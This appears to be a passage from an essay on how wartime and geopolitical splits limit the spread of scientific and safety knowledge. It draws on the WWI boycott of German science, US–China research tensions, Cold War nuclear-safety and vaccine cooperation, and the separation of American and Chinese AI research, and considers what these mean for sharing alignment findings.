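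Economists therefore look for a sharper break, in which scientists who relied on foreign work lost access to it at a known date, and compare them with similar scientists who relied on it less. A war may reduce everyone's output, but if the scientists who used foreign work lose more than their colleagues, the extra loss is a reasonable estimate of what that work was worth to them.

### The boycott of German science

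The best case study is the First World War. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied it in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), using records of papers, professors, prizes and patents. Science was very international before 1914, but the war divided it between the Allies, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary.

Scientists remained divided after the First World War ended. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending the army's conduct in Belgium. Allied scientists later founded an International Research Council, which kept scientists from the Central powers out of Allied associations and most international meetings. Every international conference in 1919 excluded Germans, and about half still did in 1924 and 1925. The organisers of the Solvay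 conference, a small meeting of leading physicists, made an exception for Albert Einstein, but he declined to go in 1924 because they had not invited any of his German colleagues. The boycott formally ended in June 1926.

Journals also arrived late. Harvard's librarians stamped each issue on arrival. The stamps show that one German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach them before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it.

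### How far citations fell

Iaria and his co-authors examined papers published in 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. Most of the journals did not print authors' addresses, so they digitised two directories of the world's university professors to find out who worked where. For each paper, they then calculated what share of its citations to research from the previous five years went to the author's own country, to other countries on the same side, and to enemy countries.

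They report that citations to enemy research fell by about 85%, which is easy to misread. The figure is the change in the gap between the enemy share and the home share, divided by the pre-war enemy share, so a rise in citations to home research also counts towards it. The same calculation gives a fall of 131% for citations to the most-cited 1% of papers, which would be impossible as an ordinary percentage. Because the three shares must add up to 100%, one can work back from the published figures to the approximate shares:

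| Origin of the cited research | Before the war | After 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Author's own country | 60% | 70% |
| Other countries on the same side | 14% | 17% |
| Enemy countries | 26% | 13% |

Scientists therefore cut the share of their citations going to enemy research by about half. The replacement citations went mostly to work from their own country, and the share going to foreign allies rose only slightly. Papers from neutral countries did not turn away from foreign research.

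The two sides also came to work on different subjects. The economists measured this with a program that learns which words tend to occur in similar titles, so it treats a title containing "manifold" as close to one containing "topology". They looked for the most similar recent title from each side. After 1914, similarity to enemy titles fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to home titles, while similarity to allied titles did not change significantly. The database gives every title in English, so different vocabularies are unlikely to explain the result. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons, hardly changed it. The divergence appeared during the war, and the two sides began to converge again in the 1920s.

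### Lost knowledge or refusal to cite?

Iaria and colleagues found two signs that citations did not fall simply because angry scientists refused to cite enemy papers they had read, in which case no knowledge would have been lost. A French chemist angry at Germany would presumably have stopped citing old German papers too, but citations to foreign papers from 1903 to 1913 did not fall after 1914. The results were also much the same when chemists were excluded, though scientists on the other side resented them most because of their work on poison gas.

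This is good evidence against deliberate refusal to cite, but it doesn't rule out refusal to read. Scientists already knew the important pre-war papers in their field, so one who stopped reading enemy journals out of hostility would keep citing the old work but never learn of the new. This would produce the same citation data. Whether scientists couldn't get the journals or wouldn't read them hardly matters for the spread of a finding, which doesn't reach the other side either way. But it matters for the remedy, because faster post would help only those who want to read them.

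The timing suggests that slow delivery was only part of the problem. By 1927 the German journal reached Harvard almost as fast as before the war, yet the gap between home and enemy citations was still about 19 percentage points wider after the boycott than before the war. Some of the increase reflects the five-year window, since a paper from 1927 could cite work from the boycott years, and some probably reflects lost contacts. *International Knowledge Flows* (Iaria and Waldinger, 2015), an early draft of the study, also found that some Allied work from the first years of the boycott never reached the other side.

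### The cost in papers and inventions

To measure the effect on output, the economists compared fields that had relied on enemy research with fields that had not. American biochemists had relied on Germany, and 32% of their citations to leading research went to the enemy side. For American biologists, 6% went to the enemy side and 67% to American work. Both groups worked in the United States, where no battles took place.

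Data on 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 imply that American biochemists each published about 0.15 fewer papers a year after 1914, relative to American biologists, a drop of about a third. Losing access to enemy work among the most-cited 1% of papers reduced output more than twice as much as losing the same amount of access to enemy work in the top 3%.

The loss of exchange also hurt invention. The economists counted the words that each scientist was the first to use in a title, as a sign of a new concept, and then searched 2.5 million American patents for those words. For example, the American physicist Albert Hull introduced "magnetron" in a title in 1923, and the word later appeared in 997 patents as the device became important in radar and microwave ovens. After 1914, scientists who had relied on top enemy research introduced fewer new words, and fewer that appeared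 in patents 15 to 30 years later. Their chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell almost to zero, but the exact size of this effect is doubtful because such papers are rare, with only 234 nominees in the whole sample.

The economists checked several ways the war could have damaged research besides cutting off journals. They matched their scientists with more than 6,500 obituaries and found that those who relied on foreign work had not died in greater numbers. The effect remained when they adjusted for each country's war deaths or left out the chemists. It also appears among American scientists alone, though the estimate is less precise.

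Some of the loss may have come from the general disruption of foreign contact, with the boycott adding to it. Scientists who had relied on foreign allies also lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on the enemy. For the top 1% of papers, the difference between the two groups' losses could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but it is much clearer with stricter controls and a broader definition of leading research. The method also measures only relative losses. If biologists filled journal pages that biochemists left empty, science as a whole lost less than the comparison suggests.

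Neither side clearly lost more. In the published paper, citations fell somewhat more among the Allies, but in the 2015 draft the effect was larger among the Central powers. Losses differed more clearly by ability. Scientists with above-average records before the war lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest, counted in papers, new words and the other measures, but the less productive scientists lost a larger share of their earlier output.

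### The China Initiative

The United States and China have had a partial break, though not a boycott of this kind. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative to pursue people suspected of stealing trade secrets and research for the Chinese government. Prosecutors brought only 77 cases. Critics objected that the programme singled out ethnically Chinese researchers, and that many cases were about undeclared foreign ties rather than espionage. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, also began investigating foreign influence among scientists.

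Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, compared ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, identified by their names, with other US researchers who had similar earlier careers. After 2016 the ethnically Chinese researchers' output fell by 8 to 11% relative to the others, and they were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Those figures come from a May 2025 revision. The estimated fall in the first version was up to 6% (Fortune, 2024), so the estimate probably depends a good deal on choices of data and method.

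Ganguli and MacGarvie attribute this fall to the China Initiative, but Flynn and colleagues date the start of the break to 2016, two years before the programme began, and argue that fear contributed more to it than prosecution did. The effects reached ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people with Chinese surnames and Western first names, whom investigators were unlikely to target. Applications and enrolments by Chinese graduate students also fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. This evidence is persuasive, but 2016 marks a general political change rather than a single event, so the cause is harder to identify than in 1914. The Chinese government was also recruiting scientists to return home, although its main schemes had begun years earlier.

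Ethnically Chinese students also became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and the drop was larger among those from top universities. They became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, but no more likely to stay in China. Flynn and his co-authors estimate that, as a result, about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students in science and engineering did not come to the United States between 2016 and 2019. These students would have carried tacit knowledge in both directions.

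### Americans with Chinese partners, and Chinese with American ones

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of the medical investigations on more than 113,000 American life scientists. It compared those who had worked with partners in China between 2010 and 2014 with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. Scientists with Chinese partners became less productive once the investigations began, especially when papers were weighted by citations. The decline was greater in fields that had more funding from the institutes and more joint work with China. In interviews, scientists described being reluctant to start or continue projects with China, and then losing students, collaborators and laboratory access.

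Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that in the fields the investigations affected most, the United States and China both published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world did. The 2020 figures are hard to interpret because the pandemic closed borders and laboratories and diverted a lot of medical research.

Aghion and his co-authors, whose work Ganguli and MacGarvie summarise, compared Chinese researchers who had American collaborators to those with ties to Europe. Afterwards, those with American ties received fewer citations and published less in top journals. The losses were largest for the most productive researchers, as in the First World War, and for those in fields that Americans dominate.

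Flynn and his co-authors found no such loss in China, but they studied a different kind of tie. They compared researchers in China who mostly cited American work with those who mostly cited British work, and found no significant difference in output up to 2019. Researchers can still read American papers online when relations sour, even if their American collaborators stop answering emails. If that explains the difference, losing a colleague reduces output more than losing touch with a literature. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two studies also use different measures of output.

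Chinese researchers used American work less after 2016, even though they could still read it. The American share of their citations fell by about 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or 6.5% of its usual level. The fall was more than twice as large, in percentage points, for recent work in the top 1%. American teams' citations of Chinese papers did not change relative to those of British teams. On this evidence, the flow of ideas weakened mainly from the United States to China, while the clearest loss of output was among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States.

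### How far did new partners replace old ones?

Joint American and Chinese publications peaked at 47,118 in 2020, according to figures from the economists Xie and Freeman, cited by Ganguli and MacGarvie. The share of Chinese articles with an American co-author had already begun to fall around 2017, and by 2022 it was down 5.2 percentage points.

Xie and Freeman also compared the countries that China collaborated with in 2015 and in 2022. The United States' share of this joint work was 15.4 percentage points lower in 2022, while the share of other Western countries was 10.2 points higher and that of India and the Middle East 5.2 points higher. Shares always add up to 100%, so other countries' gains had to equal the American loss whether or not the total number of collaborations grew. The proportion of all Chinese papers with any foreign co-author fell after 2019, which suggests that new foreign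 partners only partly made up for the lost American ones. Aghion and his co-authors found that Chinese researchers took on new co-authors outside the United States, but it is unclear how many of them were in China.

Work with new partners may also have less impact at first. Ganguli and MacGarvie point to a "pivot penalty", the finding that scientists' work has less impact when they move away from their earlier topics. A brief from the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that China's political controls and strict data rules make foreign researchers hesitate to work with it, though the brief expects broad American barriers to drive some of them to China anyway.

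American reluctance has outlasted the China Initiative. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American policymakers and scientists research proposals that were identical except that a key partner worked in either China or Germany. Both groups were less willing to back the proposals with a partner in China, and more inclined to attach conditions. The pattern was similar across fields and among Asian scientists. An American seeking a grant therefore has a reason to choose a partner in Germany over one in China, even when the rules allow either.

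### Where alignment research differs

It would be hard to tell who in alignment research depended on whom before a split, because much of the work is too recent to have the kind of record these studies used. Iaria and his co-authors used nine years of pre-war citations to measure which fields relied on enemy work, and Flynn and his co-authors used five years of earlier papers to do the same for researchers in China.

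The economists also count journal articles, mostly by university scientists, while companies do a good deal of alignment work and may post the results on their own websites or keep them private. A company that pays for its own research has no federal grant to lose, so it would feel the pressure that medical scientists felt less directly. A split might therefore harm alignment research less than it harmed biochemistry, especially if companies already withhold most of what a rival could use. It might also do more harm, if both sides rely heavily on the few results that companies publish. We can't settle this from the historical studies, although the finding about the top 1% of papers is a reason to worry about the second possibility.

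The two studies also don't measure the effect of a delay of a few months, which matters more for warnings about AI models. Flynn's publication data end in 2019, three years after the break, and the patents that Iaria and his co-authors searched came at least 15 years after the science.

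## Did knowledge about safety cross between enemies?

The journal studies measure research that scientists were free to publish. Methods for preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions were mostly secret, and a government that shared them was improving an enemy's arsenal. But it also had a strong reason to share them, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities however well the Americans guarded their own weapons. These methods are the closest Cold War precedent for safety findings about AI.

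### A lock and a sensor

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the bases that year and found a lone American sentry guarding an ally's aircraft, which were carrying American bombs. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, developed the permissive action link, a lock that stops a weapon from working until someone enters a code held by the proper authorities. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy these locks for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces.

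The first permissive action links were simple switches whose principle an engineer could explain in a sentence. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead and disable it after a few wrong codes.

An environmental sensing device guards against accidents by keeping the arming circuit disconnected until it detects the conditions of real use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a lorry or burns in a plane crash never goes through those conditions, so it cannot arm. Engineers have to know how the missile flies and how the warhead's circuits work to build one of these devices.

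### Why some methods travel and others do not

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States helped some rivals with nuclear safety and refused others. He argues that it depended on how complex the safety method was. A simple method is like a seatbelt. An engineer who has heard that a strap across the body holds a passenger in place during a crash can make one without seeing the original.

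A complex method is harder to pass on because it depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both sides have to work together. It also has to fit the weapon it protects, so they can hardly discuss it without revealing how their weapons are built, and neither side will take that risk with strangers. Ding concludes that complex methods spread only where the engineers already meet regularly, and he tests this on four cases.

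**The Soviet Union, 1961 to 1963.** The Kennedy administration wanted Moscow to lock its weapons too, so it shared the basic idea of the permissive action link, a coded lock. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan in December 1962. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings on the dangers of nuclear war. The Americans handed over no designs, and American and Soviet weapons engineers had almost no contact. The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its own weapons, but the influence of the American hints is hard to judge because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to control their generals tightly.

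**China, 1990 to 1999.** The United States withheld complex methods from China, although Chinese weapons scientists had asked for help years before. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts this history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). In 1982 Agnew, a retired director of the laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links. He took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

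In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on strict handling rules to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design that prevents a nuclear explosion if the ordinary explosive around the core goes off at a single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. That October, scientists at the Chinese weapons academy in Mianyang told Hecker they were interested in working together on weapons safety, and he recommended the collaboration to the Energy Department.

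The State Department limited the programme to protecting nuclear materials and stopping the spread of weapons. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Most of Washington worried about espionage and about China's links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. As the programme grew to include civilian institutes, the Americans lost touch with the Chinese weapons designers they had begun to know. In 1999, a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the Chinese government broke off contact with the American laboratories.

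**Pakistan, 1998 to 2003.** Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize one, and they considered supplying locks called permissive action links. They decided against it and gave simpler help, such as equipment for guarding nuclear sites. Pakistan worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon, and that installing it could show the Americans how the weapon worked. Engineers from the two countries had no history of working together that might have calmed those fears.

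**Russia, 1994 to 2007.** American and Soviet weapons scientists had worked together in 1988, when each team measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Hecker first visited the two main Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, soon after the Soviet collapse, and a programme of direct cooperation between American and Russian laboratories followed. In December 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. Under the agreement, the United States shared complex methods that it was refusing to share with China at the time. Doel writes that the American and Russian teams developed new security mechanisms for the Russian arsenal and put them into use.

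### How much can four cases establish?

| Recipient | Method | Contact between weapons engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Very little | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Some, under tight restrictions | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | Shared |

The pattern fits Ding's theory exactly, but only one of the four cases involves a complex method that crossed, so other things that set Russia apart in the 1990s could explain the result equally well. The Soviet collapse had left Russia's nuclear complex short of money and in turmoil, and Washington feared for the security of its weapons. American officials also wanted to reduce nuclear dangers in China, but Hecker found no comparable turmoil when he visited. Russia was also nearly equal to the United States as a nuclear power.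 The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out about 45 before it stopped in 1996. An American engineer explaining a safety device to a Russian therefore gave away much less about weapon design than he would have to a Chinese colleague.

Hecker's account makes it harder to separate the effect of contact from that of politics. The Chinese laboratories were eager for contact in 1994, and it was mainly the American government that kept it narrow. If the same distrust caused both the lack of contact and the refusal to share, more meetings between engineers might not have changed the decision. Similarly, the officials who turned Agnew down in 1982 cited a treaty, not the difficulty of explaining the locks.

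Hecker does support Ding on one point, that a description of the permissive action link was evidently not enough for what the Chinese scientists wanted. The idea had been public for twenty years when they asked Agnew for help.

Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories have worked together since about 1992, which provides another useful test. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links, which would fit Ding's theory well. But a review of open Russian sources found plenty of joint work on weapons science and hardly any on safety or security. Both countries would probably keep weapons safety out of print, so the scarcity of published work doesn't prove much. Still, laboratories may be able to meet for decades without discussing safety.

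Like Ding, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of the locks that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. That seems right for complex methods, which probably require regular contact. But four cases can't show that contact is sufficient, and the Chinese case suggests that a government also has to want to cooperate.

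### Objections to helping a rival

The most serious objection to sharing safety technology is that safer weapons may tempt a state to take more risks with them. American history gives this some support, since locks made it easier for Washington to leave nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. China depended on handling rules for safety, and a government that trusted its locks might relax those rules, for example by storing warheads on their missiles instead of separately. Those who favour sharing reply that a state afraid of a surprise attack will spread its weapons out anyway, and that dispersed weapons without locks are the worst outcome. A lock removes a useful restraint if the rival is held back by fear of accidents, but if military doctrine or lack of money holds it back, the lock reduces the danger without encouraging risk.

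Another objection is that help rewards countries for building nuclear weapons, though it is hard to believe that any government would accept the expense and sanctions just to get help with safety. The treaty that officials cited to Agnew forbids helping a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China did so in 1964, so the legal argument looks weak in its case. The argument is stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, but Pakistan already had its weapons, and refusing to help would not remove them.

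Politicians also have electoral reasons to refuse, because voters hear about help given to an enemy but never see the accident that a shared safety device prevented. After the Cox Report, a Chinese general said that cooperation between the weapons laboratories could resume only if the Americans stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, told Hecker that he could get officials to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The laboratories never resumed full cooperation.

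The accusation of Chinese spying was partly true. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information about American warheads by spying, and that this probably sped up some of its later work. But the panel also urged the government to weigh the value of laboratory contacts for safety and for control over weapons, and Hecker writes that Congress and the government ignored this advice. Hecker is not neutral, since he promoted the cooperation and ran the laboratory at the centre of the scandal. Still, the spying accusations against Los Alamos remain unproven after nearly thirty years.

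The last objection is that sharing reveals weaknesses. Knowing exactly how a lock works makes it easier to defeat, and a state that asks for help may expose flaws in its own weapons. The usual reply is that a state can share the principle and leave its rival to do the engineering. That works for a simple method, but a complex one requires sharing more detail, and Ding's theory predicts that governments will then hold back.

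RAND adds that technical help with safety might also advance a rival's capabilities, and suggests sticking to safer topics, such as risk management procedures and incident reports.

### Safety knowledge that took a civilian route

Some safety knowledge did reach China, through civilian institutes. From 1984, American laboratories trained Chinese specialists to track and measure nuclear material so that nobody could steal it unnoticed. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials and managers a complete system for protecting such material. Cooperation with civilian institutes resumed in the 2000s. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, joint teams improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive materials.

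Hecker believes that the Chinese weapons sites learned from the civilian ones, but says he can't be sure how much they adopted because the Americans had lost direct contact with the weapons complex. The work with civilians had official support on both sides and did not require anyone to discuss warheads. But according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security foundation, rivalry has since derailed official cooperation in this area.

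### The explosion at Kyshtym

During the Cold War, incident reports crossed between enemies less well than any other kind of safety knowledge. They should have been easier to share than locks, because a written description is usually enough.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the southern Urals, after its cooling system failed. The explosion contaminated a large area, and the Soviet government kept the accident secret. A Copenhagen newspaper reported a catastrophic accident in April 1958, though it blamed weapons tests, and an Austrian paper carried another account in 1959. According to *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, almost nothing reached the Western press for decades because of the CIA's secrecy.

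The explosion became widely known by accident. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled biochemist who had also written the history of Lysenko's campaign against genetics, mentioned it in passing in *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), a *New Scientist* article about the political awakening of Soviet scientists. Nuclear experts doubted the claim, so he set out to prove it using the Soviet Union's own journals.

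He reasoned that Soviet ecologists would not have passed up the chance to study so much radioactive land. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) describes how he collected their published research on radioactivity in lakes and streams, and in the plants and animals living there. He worked out where the research had been done from the species the papers mentioned, and could estimate the size of the affected area from the levels of contamination.

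Another émigré, the scientist Lev Tumerman, supported him. Tumerman had driven through the area in 1960, and he recalled a road sign telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and villages where only the chimneys were left. In 1979 researchers at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, applied Medvedev's method to more than 150 Soviet articles and also concluded that there was a vast contaminated area.

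American scientists could not establish what had caused the contamination near Kyshtym. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a Los Alamos report, accepted that the land was contaminated but denied that a waste tank had exploded. They blamed years of carelessness, arguing that leaky reactors had released radioactive cooling water into the Techa River, which carries about a thousandth as much water as the Columbia, the river that cooled the American reactors at Hanford. They also argued that acid fumes from a 150-metre chimney had killed the trees. They were right that the plant had polluted the river, but a tank had exploded too.

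Americans most needed to know the cause, because the Hanford plant stored its own radioactive waste in underground steel tanks, including 149 single-shell tanks built between 1944 and 1964. When Stanley Auerbach of Oak Ridge briefed the NRC, which regulates American reactors, a commissioner asked whether the findings would be useful to the agency. Auerbach replied that he couldn't judge.

Soviet censors had passed the ecological papers because they left out the accident. Readers abroad could therefore work out its effects but not its lesson, which was that the cooling must never fail. According to the environmental group Bellona (2017), an official account appeared only in 1986, when the Soviet government included details in a report to the United Nations about Chernobyl.

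### Reactor operators after Chernobyl

The Soviet government could not hide Chernobyl for long. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later its fallout set off radiation alarms at a Swedish power station. The accident also frightened people everywhere about nuclear power, so every company that ran a reactor had reason to care how safely the others ran theirs.

Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Nearly all of the 150 organisations that ran nuclear plants, in 31 countries, came to sign its charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's electricity generating board, told them, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) lists WANO's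 aims as faster exchange of information, a shared database and direct contact between staff at different plants.

Members of the association report incidents, and according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, a team drawn from the regional centres writes them up for members to read on a secure website. Members also send experienced staff to inspect one another's plants. These visits can pass on tacit knowledge. For example, an operator planning to replace its steam generators can talk to one that has already done it.

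Members agree to this openness because the association keeps what it learns confidential. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* quotes the association's outgoing chairman, Tom Mitchell, as saying that operators need to be able to have "really open, direct, conversations with each other". But this confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works, and it deprives the public of information that might have put pressure on a careless operator.

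It also developed slowly. According to WANO, the first inspection by fellow operators took place in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, and its first major report on lessons from incidents came out in 1998. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan happened at a member's plant, and WANO then set up a commission of senior executives, which recommended changes to the association.

Even so, WANO has outlasted the period of good relations in which it began. It now covers about 460 reactors and has kept its Moscow centre through Russia's invasion of Ukraine and occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. A fifth centre is planned for Shanghai. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'* reports that a meeting of more than 400 delegates from 35 countries urged members to prepare their plants for armed conflict.

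Reactor operators could cooperate more easily than weapons laboratories. Power plants in different countries rarely compete for customers, and a reactor's cooling pumps reveal little about its country's bombs. The association shows that such an arrangement can survive a later breakdown in relations, but it began when Gorbachev was opening up the Soviet Union, so it doesn't show that operators could have set up something similar in 1957.

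### Polio vaccine

The polio vaccine is an example of safety knowledge that crossed between enemies at the height of the Cold War. Before vaccines, polio paralysed about 650,000 people a year worldwide, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited in Orsini and Martini's *Albert Bruce Sabin* (2022). The American virologist Albert Sabin had developed three weakened strains of the virus that people could safely swallow. But by the mid-1950s, many American children had received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine, which protected 80 to 90% of them, so it was hard to find enough unvaccinated children for a large trial of a new one.

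Between 1956 and 1959, Albert Sabin travelled to the Soviet Union and worked on his polio vaccine with the virologist Mikhail Chumakov and his colleagues, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*. The American State Department and its Soviet counterpart negotiated quietly to let Sabin bring in his strains, according to *Global Vaccinations*, and Soviet factories were the first to produce the vaccine on an industrial scale. The trials began with 20,000 children and grew to 10 million, as *Fool's-gold science* notes. Eventually, about 100 million people under 20 received the vaccine.

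Western doctors then had to decide whether to believe the Soviet results. The trials had no placebo group, and the doctors could not check the records from abroad. In 1959 the World Health Organization sent Dorothy Horstmann, a virologist at Yale, to examine the work in person, and her favourable report helped persuade them. American regulators licensed Sabin's vaccine in the early 1960s.

*Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) presents the joint vaccine work as one of the most productive contacts between the two countries in the Cold War. Much of the complexity of Sabin's polio vaccine was in the virus itself, which Soviet factories could grow without knowing every step he had taken to weaken it. Sharing it exposed no military secrets, and neither country could gain from polio in the other. Each side also got something it needed and could not easily have had alone,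 a trial for the Americans and a vaccine for the Soviet Union.

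## How far have American and Chinese AI research already separated?

American and Chinese AI researchers work together routinely, whereas large joint projects between American and Soviet scientists, such as Sabin and Chumakov's work on the polio vaccine, were rare. In the decade to early 2025, American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together, more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

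That total is a poor measure of separation. It could hide a recent fall, and researchers in two countries that publish so much would write many papers together even if they preferred other partners. Detecting a separation requires comparing the number of joint papers with the number expected from how much each country publishes.

### More links, but fewer than expected

Gallo and colleagues analyzed 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, along with 1.2 million papers from other fields that cite them. For each year and each pair of countries, they counted the papers coauthored by researchers in both countries and the citations between the two countries' papers.

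Raw counts of joint papers mislead because some countries collaborate far more than others. In 2021, Italian researchers wrote 198 AI papers with French colleagues and Tunisian researchers wrote only 52, but France was a more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy. It accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's 352 international joint papers and about 5% of Italy's 3,630.

To put all pairs on one scale, the team had a computer generate random versions of each year's network. In these versions every country keeps, on average, its real number of joint papers and its real number of partner countries, but chance decides who works with whom. The team then calculated a score for each pair:

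z = (observed links − expected links) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number of links varies across random versions. If a pair would write 1,000 joint papers by chance, with a standard deviation of 50, but actually wrote 900, its score is −2.

Between 2000 and 2021, the number of joint American and Chinese papers and citations between the two countries rose, but the scores for both fell further below zero.

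A score can fall even if the relationship hasn't weakened, because it also depends on the number of papers. Suppose two countries always write 10% fewer joint papers than expected. If 100 are expected and the standard deviation is 10, they write 90 and score −1. If 10,000 are expected and the standard deviation is 100, they write 9,000 and score −10. Gallo and his co-authors repeated the analysis with a correction for variance and found a stronger American–Chinese divergence, so growth in the number of papers probably doesn't explain it alone. The scores still don't show how many joint papers are missing.

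Politics can't explain all of the separation, because the two countries were already drifting apart in the 2000s, before the China Initiative began in 2018. Most of the other large producers of AI research were drifting apart too, including Europe's largest, which have no comparable rivalry. Perhaps a big research community finds most of the partners it needs at home or among smaller neighbours.

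The more unusual result concerns other countries. The team looked at how the 30 most productive countries moved in relation to the United States and China, counting both joint papers and citations:

| Direction of movement, 2000–2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

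Gallo and his co-authors see countries tied to both the United States and China as bridges. A safety finding from Shanghai could reach California through a laboratory in Paris or Tokyo that works with both. That is plausible, but the data cover all of AI, and a French group that works with Chinese colleagues on image recognition would not necessarily hear about Chinese alignment research. The data also end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

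### Is the American citation rate unusual?

The American rate of 0.48 for Chinese papers in 2020, across all of science, is easier to interpret beside other countries' rates from the same National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics data:

| Country | Rate at which its papers cite Chinese ones | Rate at which Chinese papers cite its papers |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Australia | 0.67 | 0.95 |
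| Japan | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Russia | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Canada | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Britain | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Germany | 0.46 | 0.56 |

German scientists cited Chinese work slightly less than Americans did, and British scientists only slightly more, so the low American rate looks more like a Western habit than a result of the rivalry with China. Chinese scientists cited American papers more readily than papers from any other country in the data except South Korea and Australia.

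These rates are high compared with the legacy of the Cold War. Relative to each country's output, American papers cited Chinese work more than four times as often as Russian work. But the data cover a single year, so they can't show a trend, and AI may differ from the rest of science.

The imbalance matters more for safety findings than the overall level. If alignment research follows the same pattern, American teams are more likely to overlook Chinese results than the reverse.

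### What happened after 2019

Some of the best evidence on recent years comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that analysed more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies it considers critical, of which AI is only a part. In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, ASPI reports that joint American and Chinese work peaked in 2019 and has fallen since, though the United States remains China's largest single partner. American scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, compared with slightly more than a quarter now.

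ASPI also corrected for the growth of research. It divided the weighted number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' total output:

collaboration intensity = joint papers ÷ √(American papers × Chinese papers)

Suppose American output stays at 100 papers a year while China's grows from 25 to 100, and joint papers rise from 10 to 12. The intensity falls from 10 ÷ √(100 × 25) = 0.20 to 12 ÷ √(100 × 100) = 0.12, even though there are more joint papers. On this measure, collaboration between the US and China is falling back towards its 2005 level. China produced 13% of the world's research on these technologies then, and it produces nearly 40% now.

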